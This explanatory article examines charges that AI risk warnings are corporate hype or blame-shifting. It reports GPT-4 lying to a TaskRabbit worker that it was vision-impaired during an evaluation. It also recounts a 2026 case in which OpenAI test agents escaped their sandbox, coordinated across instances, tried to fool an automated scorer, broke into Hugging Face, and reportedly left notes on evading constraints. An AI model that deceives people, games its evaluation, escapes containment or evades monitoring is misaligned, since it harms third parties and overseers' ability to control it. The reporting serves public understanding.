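# Accusations of self-serving motives in the dispute over AI misuse and AI misalignment

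## The two risks, the two accusations and how a motive argument works

Researchers think the two main ways advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe are misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system, either intentionally or by using it against its rules. Misalignment means that an AI system acts on aims its developers and users did not want it to have. Companies, governments, investors and academics disagree about which deserves more worry, and some of the sharpest disagreement is about motive. Critics say that people who warn of misalignment are advertising, and that people who warn of misuse are shifting the blame to users and foreign adversaries.

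The usual example of catastrophic misuse is a biological weapon. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen. A language model gives an untrained person expert knowledge about deadly pathogens, other AI tools help design a strain that spreads more easily or resists treatment, and cheap gene synthesis lets a small group make it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a consensus statement in which experts who met in London in April 2026 warned that better AI is lowering the expertise such an attack requires. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that some experts think novices would still have significant difficulty getting equipment and regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures.

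The standard example of misalignment risk is an AI takeover. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) imagine a system that is far better than humans at virtually all intellectual work and has goals its designers didn't intend. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so the system would have reason to acquire them and to prevent people from interfering. If it were capable enough, humanity would lose control of its own future. They consider this argument credible but not yet established. Expert opinion ranges from those who think such an outcome is implausible to those who think human extinction is possible.

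Reducing one risk can increase the other. A would-be dictator needs an AI that obeys, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier. The remedies also affect different people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), proposes to counter misuse by securing the model against theft, restricting who may use it and monitoring what they do. For misalignment, it proposes better training and oversight of the model, with a second line of defence that treats the model like an untrusted insider. A government that fears misuse most will therefore scrutinise users and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change, while one that fears misalignment most will scrutinise developers. Almost everyone in the dispute has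 a stake in which risk governments fear most.

### The hype charge

The hype charge is the accusation that a warning about AI exaggerates its power in order to sell it or to raise its maker's standing. The strongest form of the charge doesn't require anyone to be lying. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists what a technology company gains when people talk about extinction. Such talk makes the product sound powerful, attracts recruits and investors, and gets executives the attention of regulators, who hear that the danger is terrifying and that only the companies understand it. It may also lead to burdensome rules that large firms can afford and small rivals cannot, which is one form of regulatory capture. And it draws attention away from questions about copyright, surveillance and pay. A company gains these benefits whether or not the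 warning is true, even when the person giving it is an academic with nothing to sell.

Scholars of AI ethics make the charge most often. The researcher Timnit Gebru has called the extinction narrative a diversion, promoted by the same people who put large sums into AI companies. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) asks who benefits from circulating these fears. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that alarm can justify both more corporate investment and regulation that entrenches those who already hold power. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) extends the criticism to optimism. It examines essays by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and finds that each claims to avoid hype and then produces it at length. Amodei had explained that he used to concentrate on risks partly because companies that talk up AI's benefits can sound like propagandists.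 On this reading, a developer is selling whether it promises benefits or warns of dangers, so the charge is hard to escape and hard to test.

Rival developers have made a milder complaint. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that AI's current problems deserve full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on doomsday scenarios at the AI Safety Summit. As Swoboda and colleagues report their remarks, neither man accused anyone of insincerity. Investors in start-ups and advocates of open-weight models tend to emphasise the regulatory part of the charge, since they would face the compliance costs and limits on publishing a model's parameters.

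The weakest part of the charge is the claim that warnings of extinction caused the boom in AI investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the talk caused the increase. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT drew interest and investment into generative AI, and the faster development that followed raised more concern about extinction. That answers the causal claim, but not the more modest claim that companies profit from the warnings.

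### The blame-shifting charge

The blame-shifting charge is that a speaker describes a danger in a way that moves responsibility from themselves to someone or something else. Here too, the strong version doesn't depend on any statement in the warning being false. Hackers may really be attacking power grids with AI, but the accuser objects that the speaker emphasizes one cause and one culprit and leaves out whoever built the tool, sold it or declined to regulate it.

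Critics of military AI direct this criticism at governments. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that policy has focused on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons while armed forces already use AI for surveillance and for choosing targets. For instance, an American executive order of 2023 based its reporting rules on the computing power used in training, with a threshold that almost no existing model reached, so the rules did not cover the military's current uses. Khlaaf and colleagues leave open whether the omission was deliberate, and their case does not depend on it, because the gap in the rules is the same either way.

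The charge has an older academic origin. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts had come to sort AI's dangers into misuse and accidents, where "accident" covered any harm from a system behaving in ways nobody intended. They argued that both words focus attention on the last step before the harm, and so on the last person or system involved. Policymakers then restrict dangerous tools, punish culprits and ask engineers to be more careful, but overlook the earlier steps.

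Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a person in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that a car that braked too readily would look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better vision software would not have fixed these problems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to add a "structural" perspective that considers competition and incentives. They did not accuse anyone of choosing the words "misuse" and "accident" to hide such pressures.

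Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, came closer to an accusation. Krueger argues that calling a disaster an accident absolves the people who built and released the system, while calling it misuse suggests a villain who wanted the result. Krueger thinks most of the danger comes from ordinary selfish people who will accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. Several readers disagreed about what the words imply. Rohin Shah replied that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, and that "structural" is the term that suggests nobody in particular did wrong. Neither side offered a survey of how these labels affect whom people blame.

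Shah is also first author of the Google DeepMind paper, and Dafoe is a co-author. The paper defines misuse as a user instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. Because both definitions depend on the developer's intent, neither covers harm that the developer intended or that a military customer causes with the developer's approval. The paper names structural risks but sets them aside because they often need new norms or institutions and a developer can do less about them. That limit is sensible for an engineering paper, but a critic would also have predicted it from a developer, and the wording alone cannot show whether engineering scope or self-interest explains it.

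### What a motive argument can establish

A motive argument is an argument for doubting a claim because the person making it gains if others believe it. People outside a technical field can hardly do without such arguments. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* advises policymakers who cannot judge a claim themselves on how to decide which experts to believe. It tells them to ask, among other things, about the experts' interests and biases, their track records, and how many other experts agree with them.

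An accusation of self-serving motives can mean three different things. Suppose the head of an AI company warns that its next model might escape human control, and a critic answers that the warning is good for the share price. The critic may mean that the executive does not believe the warning, a claim about a state of mind that private messages or inconsistent conduct would support. Or the critic may mean that the warning is poor evidence, since a company in that position would issue it whether or not it was true. Or the critic may mean that the model will not escape control, which is a claim about the model. None of these claims implies the others, since an executive can sincerely believe a false warning or cynically issue a true one for money. The word "hype" is ambiguous because it combines all three claims.

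Someone who concludes that a claim is false just because the speaker gains from it commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether it is true. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that voters will not elect her otherwise. Her reason for holding the position does not make it wrong. Klement allows that origins sometimes do matter. A belief that comes from a reliable process, such as looking at a cat from a few feet away in daylight, is probably true. But an *unreliable* process does not make a belief probably false, since a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random is still right half the time. To infer falsity, the critic would have to show that the process is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces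 false beliefs much more often than true ones. Commercial interest is rarely anti-reliable, because it leads a company to make profitable claims, and some of those are true.

Logic textbooks cover a related argument, the circumstantial *ad hominem*. *Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy* (2006) describes it as tracing an opponent's position to self-interest or dogmatic bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of a study by industrialists which finds that their own factories pollute within legal limits. Readers may reject the study as self-serving even though it may be sound.

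Readers still don't have to take the industrialists' word, just as jurors don't have to take the word of a witness with an interest in the outcome. The Ninth Circuit's *6.9 Credibility of Witnesses*, a model instruction from an American federal appeals court, lets jurors consider that interest and then believe all of the testimony, part of it or none. In a case on FindLaw, the trial judge told jurors that interest bears on "how much credit or weight" testimony deserves. A juror who gives such testimony less weight concludes only that it proves less than it would coming from someone with no stake, and then returns to the other evidence. If there is little other evidence, the juror may end up doubting the claim a good deal, but because of that lack of evidence rather than the witness's interest.

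Courts also limit how far jurors should discount testimony because of a motive to lie. Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit Again Finds Plain Error in Use of Motive to Lie* reports that a federal appeals court faulted an instruction about a defendant's motive to lie. An innocent defendant wants an acquittal as much as a guilty one does, so jurors cannot use that wish to tell them apart. Likewise, a company would enjoy a reputation for power whether its model was dangerous or ordinary, so that motive cannot show which kind of model it has.

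### Four questions for each accusation

The same four questions apply to each accusation of hype or blame-shifting. Who gains from the framing? Would the speaker have made the claim if it were false? Has anyone independent checked the claim? What does the accuser gain?

A fair account of what a speaker gains from a statement must include what the speaker could lose. A developer that announces a dangerous model may attract investors, but it may also attract regulators and lawsuits. The account should also distinguish the people who make a statement from those who benefit from it because, as Bristow and colleagues point out, well-meaning researchers can serve corporate interests without intending to.

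Whether a speaker would have made a statement even if it were false matters more than whether the speaker gained from it. The factory owner would probably announce legal levels of pollution whatever the instruments showed, so the neighbours learn little from the announcement. If the owner announced *illegal* levels, they should take it seriously, because people seldom admit such a thing when it is untrue. Lawyers call this a statement against interest, and statisticians use a likelihood ratio to compare how likely someone is to make a statement if it is true and if it is false. With AI, it is hard to tell which statements run against interest. A company that says its model broke its rules is admitting a fault to safety regulators but, if the hype charge is right, also advertising the model to investors.

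An independent check can make a speaker's motive nearly irrelevant, but some claims are harder to check than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that researchers who test whether AI helps people make biological weapons, or who publish the results, risk breaking national security law or international treaties. Much of the relevant data is also classified, so researchers use harmless substitute tasks instead. Outside evaluators can test a model for misalignment more freely, but models now regularly detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

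Accusers have interests too. Meta published open-weight models while Clegg was playing down speculative dangers. Scholars who study present harms compete for money and attention with those who study extinction, and say so. Whittaker runs the private messaging service Signal, and *Mind the Gap* recommends that policymakers consider removing personal data from the material used to train AI. On the other side, Uuk, who helped to criticise the argument that extinction talk is a distraction, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. These interests are reasons to check the arguments, but they don't show that any of them is wrong.

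## The 2023 extinction statement and the GPT-4 test story

In May 2023 several hundred scientists, executives and public figures signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that does research and advocacy on dangers from AI. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to society such as pandemics and nuclear war. Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, wanted a short text because people might object to small details in a longer one.

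The extinction statement mentions neither misuse nor misalignment, so people who feared engineered pathogens and people who feared an AI takeover could both sign it. Hendrycks was more specific in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where he listed malicious use among the immediate risks and warned separately that future AIs could threaten human existence.

The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. No leader of Meta signed. Of the first 50 people on the Center's list, 20 worked for companies that develop AI. The other 30 included a member of Congress, a climate scientist, a former United Nations official and professors from China, Europe and North America.

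### The critics

Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker told Popular Science, for its article *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, that the statement distracts the public and regulators from exploited labour, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff accused the signatories of bluffing, though he also told the magazine that most of them meant well.

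Some of this criticism was about blame as much as hype. DAIR responded that AI's harms follow from the acts of the people and corporations that deploy it. The linguist Emily Bender likewise wanted people to worry about what corporations do in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet". On this view, a story about a rogue machine draws attention away from the company that built it.

Meredith Whittaker of Signal also doubted the danger itself. In a speech a few days after the statement, she said there was no evidence that AI was on the brink of "malevolent superintelligence" or ever would be (Meyer, 2023, *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized—it's worse than that*). In an article that The Living Library excerpts, she compared the warnings to ghost stories, which spread because people enjoy being afraid. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants companies to build AI as fast as they can,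 also dismissed the warnings that week.

The most prominent criticism came from the scientific journal Nature. Its June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop AI, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. The editorial also said that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

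Other critics looked at what the signatories did. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if industry leaders thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. This is a reasonable test of sincerity, but only for people who think the danger is imminent. An executive could believe the warning and keep building if they expected the danger later, or thought a less careful rival would take over the market. The ordinary selfish people Krueger describes could also believe the warning and keep building.

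Meyer's simpler point was that the new statement didn't call for a pause. Altman had criticised the open letter of two months earlier, which called for a six-month pause, for lacking technical nuance about where to pause. The new statement had no more nuance, but Meyer thought it appealed to executives because it made their technology sound powerful without restricting what they did. That is a good reason to give the executives' signatures little weight as evidence that they were worried, since a cynical executive could also sign without giving anything up.

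By 2026 critics were describing the warnings as a corporate strategy. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) begins with the American cigarette companies, whose executives met in 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives are doing something new by drawing attention away from documented harms and towards a possible catastrophe.

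Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. In 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement and then praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

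That sequence fits the charge, but Kayser-Bril offers no document or witness to connect the steps, and doubts that the executives ever agreed on a plan. The article also wrongly names the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic as the publishers of the May statement. The Center published it, and the executives signed it along with hundreds of others, so the article makes a non-profit's campaign look like a corporate one. Kayser-Bril's criticism of the earlier letter is better supported, since none of the executives who called for a pause then paused.

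The comparison with tobacco can also support the opposite conclusion. Swoboda and colleagues observe that tobacco and energy executives typically played down the risks of their products. An industry announcing that its product might kill everyone is therefore unusual, and Kayser-Bril agrees. But the history of tobacco doesn't show whether the announcement is a statement against interest or a new sales tactic.

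### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Baker and the *Nature* editorial share the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument and reconstruct it in two premises. One premise is that the talk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they advocate self-regulation;
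- it leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks;
- it leads politicians to focus their legislation on AI that doesn't exist yet.

The other premise is that talk that has these effects distracts from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction caused the boom in investment, and they point out that more investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. They think executives' existing power and money explain their prominence in policy debates better than talk of extinction does, since executives have dominated such debates in many industries. They accept that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but note that firms in any profitable market lobby for it. They add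 that a belief that AI could kill everyone would, if anything, strengthen the case for regulation.

Their case is weaker on how companies frame the discussion. They point out that Google's chief executive called the biased output of its Gemini image generator "unacceptable" in 2024 and took the feature offline. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. They infer that OpenAI was trying to suppress discussion of all harms rather than using one kind to hide another. But a company's response to a scandal doesn't show what it prefers to talk about when it has a choice. A company could also silence its employees about particular safety failures while its executives talked about extinction in general terms.

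Swoboda and colleagues have better evidence about legislation. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. Britain's AI Safety Summit that year focused on existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues consider this natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits discuss global warming rather than local air pollution.

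They also dispute the premise that links these effects to distraction, because attention to one risk can increase attention to another. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that pointless. They conclude that the evidence largely fails to support the argument. Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for a group that campaigns on extinction risk, so the evidence is worth examining separately.

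Much of the evidence comes from a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and admits to being closer to the people who worry about extinction. The analysis looked at new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followers of AI ethics advocates, grants, and the history of environmentalism. Interest in these advocates mostly held steady or grew after extinction became news in the spring of 2023. In a statistical model of the search data, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in interest in copyright, but a rise of 0.3 in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The association with most other topics was close to zero. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the League a three-year grant of $1.33 million, after a five-year grant of $0.57 million in 2021.

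Grunewald calls each of these indicators weak. Interest in AI was growing generally after ChatGPT appeared, so attention to present harms could have grown even if the talk of extinction slowed that growth. Foundations also take months to change their priorities.

An experiment avoids some of these problems, because researchers decide who reads about extinction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

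Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't lower ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first study and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

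One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third study, which had 4,800 participants, all American.

These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the critics' main concern, which is what regulators, legislators and newspapers do. Legislatures have time for only a limited number of bills, so they have to choose between risks, whereas participants could rate every risk highly. Reading five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage.

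Talk of extinction may also be too weak to distract the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children had the most. A critic could reply that a company can safely give a warning that alarms few voters.

### Signatories with nothing to sell

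Many signatories had no AI company to promote. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) count more than 100 AI professors among them and argue that present harms deserve attention too. Hinton had left Google shortly before signing. The environmentalist Bill McKibben signed even though AI might take attention away from climate change. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it would deal with one of these problems in time.

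The worry is also older than OpenAI, which was founded in late 2015, and Anthropic, which came later. The mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 how a machine that could improve its own intelligence might rapidly surpass people, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book about the dangers of such machines in 2014. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, so he didn't invent the idea to sell ChatGPT.

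Neither reply explains why executives repeated the warning in 2023. An executive can sincerely hold an old worry and still notice that it impresses investors. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also had plenty of AI to sell, yet both publicly played down the danger of extinction, which is some evidence against the hype charge. But OpenAI and Anthropic were younger companies with more need to persuade investors and recruits that their technology would be powerful, so the same warning might have helped them more.

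The philosopher Huw Price objected to raising motives at all. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. *Nature* had compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand, and Price thought it reckless to dismiss leading scientists in this way. He gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, in which seven people died after NASA officials reacted with disdain to engineers' warnings that cold weather could make its seals fail.

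Price considers the objection that his principle would let anyone stop anything by imagining a large enough catastrophe. He replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 percent if AI reached human-level intelligence. But Price also says that any practical answer to the objection must rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, so their reliability matters, and a financial interest is one reason to examine it. His principle is therefore a good argument for investigating the warning, but not for accepting it on an executive's word.

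### The worker who asked whether GPT-4 was a robot

The extinction statement is hard to check because it concerns the future, but another claim from that spring concerned a past event. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a document describing the model's tests and failings. The card described how GPT-4 had persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle websites use to keep out bots. Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around CAPTCHA* (2023) reproduced the steps. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, the model reasoned that it should hide that it was and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it was a person with a vision impairment, and the worker sent the solution.

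Reporters repeated the story in articles such as Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker*, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari took it to a much larger audience. On American television in 2024, he said that GPT-4 had failed the puzzle and then gone to TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs, and he concluded that AI could already manipulate people. Harari was warning about AI rather than selling it, but he was repeating a developer's impressive account of its own product. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this habit criti-hype.

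*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, calls Harari's version wildly misleading. Researchers had told the model to hire a human and given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a payment card. When it lost track of the job, they redirected it. According to the essay, the system card left out these prompts and interventions, perhaps because a frightening story is "the best advertising money can't buy".

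The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that ran the test, has published its own record, *The TaskRabbit example*, which confirms most of what *Quanta* reports. The researchers told GPT-4 in the prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs. Its task was to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a company that solves them for a fee. The researchers also gave it the name "Mary Brown", labelled as fake, and a debit card with $250. The model had no web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and described the resulting pages to it in text.

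GPT-4 wrote the advertisement, offered $20 and chose a worker, who soon opened the account. When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA. It planned to delegate the puzzle to another copy of itself, but a researcher replaced that plan with a note that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model went back to the worker, who solved the puzzle, but then another one appeared. The worker, who had already done the original job, now asked for the first time, with a laughing emoji, whether the customer was a robot. The worker accepted the model's excuse and sent a second solution, but the puzzle had timed out by the time the model submitted it, and the researcher ended the test.

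Harari was therefore wrong to suggest that hiring a human was GPT-4's idea. But GPT-4 wrote the lie and the reasoning that led to it, and nobody had told it to deny being a robot, although the fake name hinted at a disguise. *Quanta* points out that chatbots produce plausible text, and that poor eyesight is a plausible reason for needing help with a CAPTCHA. That may explain where the lie came from, but the worker still received a false answer to a direct question. The test shows that GPT-4 could deceive someone while carrying out a task it was given. It is much weaker evidence of misalignment, because the researchers set the aim.

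*How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* argues that a fair researcher would have stopped when the model forgot that it couldn't solve the puzzles. The Center explains that it let people help the model with trivial obstacles to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. That purpose is sensible, but the help makes the result a poor example of what the model could do alone.

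The critics made mistakes too. *Quanta* at one point attributes the instructions to OpenAI's researchers, though the Center ran the test. On 14 April 2026 the magazine also corrected its description of how people had guided the model.

Suspicion was useful here because it sent people to the documents. *Modern-day Ghost Stories* describes how one reader of a brief account of the episode wondered how a system that couldn't pass a CAPTCHA had managed to pay anyone. A search led the reader to an earlier analysis by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. The transcript corrected the story, but it doesn't show why OpenAI told it that way. OpenAI may have wanted publicity, or it may just have shortened a long record. The evaluator had been open early on, giving more information about the tests in METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) on 17 March, three days after GPT-4's release.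 Harari was still telling the misleading version more than a year later.

*Quanta* found a similar problem with Hinton, who had no company to promote. In a 2025 lecture, he said that a chatbot had copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced, and that it really didn't want to be shut down. *Quanta* compared this with transcripts from Apollo Research, another evaluator, in which researchers had told a chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs. Hinton replied that he had relied on a paragraph in an Anthropic system card, so he and the magazine may have had different experiments in mind. Even so, his source was a developer's document, and repeating a company's account doesn't independently confirm it, even when the speaker has nothing to sell.

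## OpenAI's models and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In the GPT-4 test, researchers chose the model's goal and carried out its commands by hand. Three years later, OpenAI ran a test with much less supervision, and its models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online.

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it gave tens of thousands of AI agents (copies of a model that carry out long tasks by themselves) problems from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. It left off safeguards that normally stop its products from helping with attacks, to see the most the models could do. Some of the problems may have had no solution, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They escaped from the isolated test environment, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face,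 where they obtained credentials and some private data. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newly released model, took part, but an internal research model carried out most of the break-in. Much of this account comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August.

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the break-in, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, though the company didn't yet know whose model it was. Hugging Face had also told law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. It found the connection to the break-in the next day and announced it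 on 21 July.

OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators also found that the agents could already produce the test answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first said that the models were trying to get the answers. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had reached each answer, but according to OpenAI it made no such check, so the break-in served no purpose.

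### The charge that it was a marketing stunt

Some people thought the incident was a publicity stunt. When the journalist Casey Newton posted about OpenAI's misbehaving models on Bluesky, one user replied that the story was "basically a marketing pitch for their models" from a company that depends on investment. Newton called this ridiculous in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

The best evidence against the stunt theory is that Hugging Face described the attack five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. If the two companies had planned it together, Hugging Face would have had to give law enforcement a false report. If OpenAI had planned it alone, it would have had to commit a real break-in for publicity.

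Hugging Face had something to gain from the story after the break-in. The company promotes open-weight models, and it said in its disclosure that its staff had used one to analyse the attack because commercial models had refused to help. Within two weeks it had joined an alliance, led by the chip maker Nvidia, that presents open models as tools for defence. Newton regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort. But Hugging Face stores other people's models and data, so it had little reason to invent a break-in to its own systems.

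The technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had also hacked one of the company's customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

Anonymous sources inside OpenAI told Reuters that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of the company's constraints. One source also said that monitoring systems had become disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters couldn't establish whether either episode was linked to the attack on Hugging Face. The Bluesky user treated even these leaks as promotion, which shows how hard it is to refute the stunt theory with evidence from OpenAI's own people.

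According to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, Reuters also reported that the two companies did not communicate until 20 July, which conflicts with OpenAI's account of its message on 17 July. Both dates fall after Hugging Face published its disclosure, so neither account fits a joint plan.

The incident also harmed OpenAI. The company paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It also delayed the release of its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena and that other states asked it to preserve documents. These setbacks don't rule out that OpenAI wanted the publicity, because a stunt can go wrong. OpenAI also gave Astra's capabilities as a separate reason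 for stronger safeguards, so the break-in may not explain the whole delay.

OpenAI's admissions in August are harder to reconcile with a stunt, because they would worry companies that trust it with sensitive data. The company admitted that its agents had also broken into its own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, and that it had taken a week to learn that they had attacked Hugging Face.

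The break-in was real, but OpenAI deserves only limited credit for admitting to it. By 21 July Hugging Face had detailed records of the attack, suspected that a leading AI developer was behind it and had reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI could reasonably expect someone to trace the attack back to it, so it had less freedom in deciding whether to admit the break-in than in deciding how to describe it.

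### A true story told to OpenAI's advantage

OpenAI (2026) titled its announcement *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. The company called the incident unprecedented and the models' abilities state of the art. It also announced that Hugging Face had joined a programme that gives security teams access to OpenAI's models, and it encouraged other defenders to apply.

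Timnit Gebru called the announcement a masterclass in branding. Combs reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that she objected to the word "partnership" for a case where one company had caught another's software breaking in. Gebru thought the branding made the incident look less serious than it was, so she was not accusing OpenAI of inventing it. Heather Ceylan, the head of information security at the software company Box, said both companies came out of the story looking great. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes her alongside Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, who called the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Hutchins had earlier been unhappy with how OpenAI responded when he reported North Korean hackers abusing ChatGPT.

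The law professor Kate Klonick developed this into an argument about regulation in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026). Klonick accepts that the break-in happened and rejects the idea that OpenAI arranged it, but objects that OpenAI described a failure of its own controls as a feat by its models. Klonick writes, "The apology doubles as an advertisement", and says the offer to Hugging Face turned the victim into a customer. Klonick adds that OpenAI had a particular reason to look powerful that summer because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

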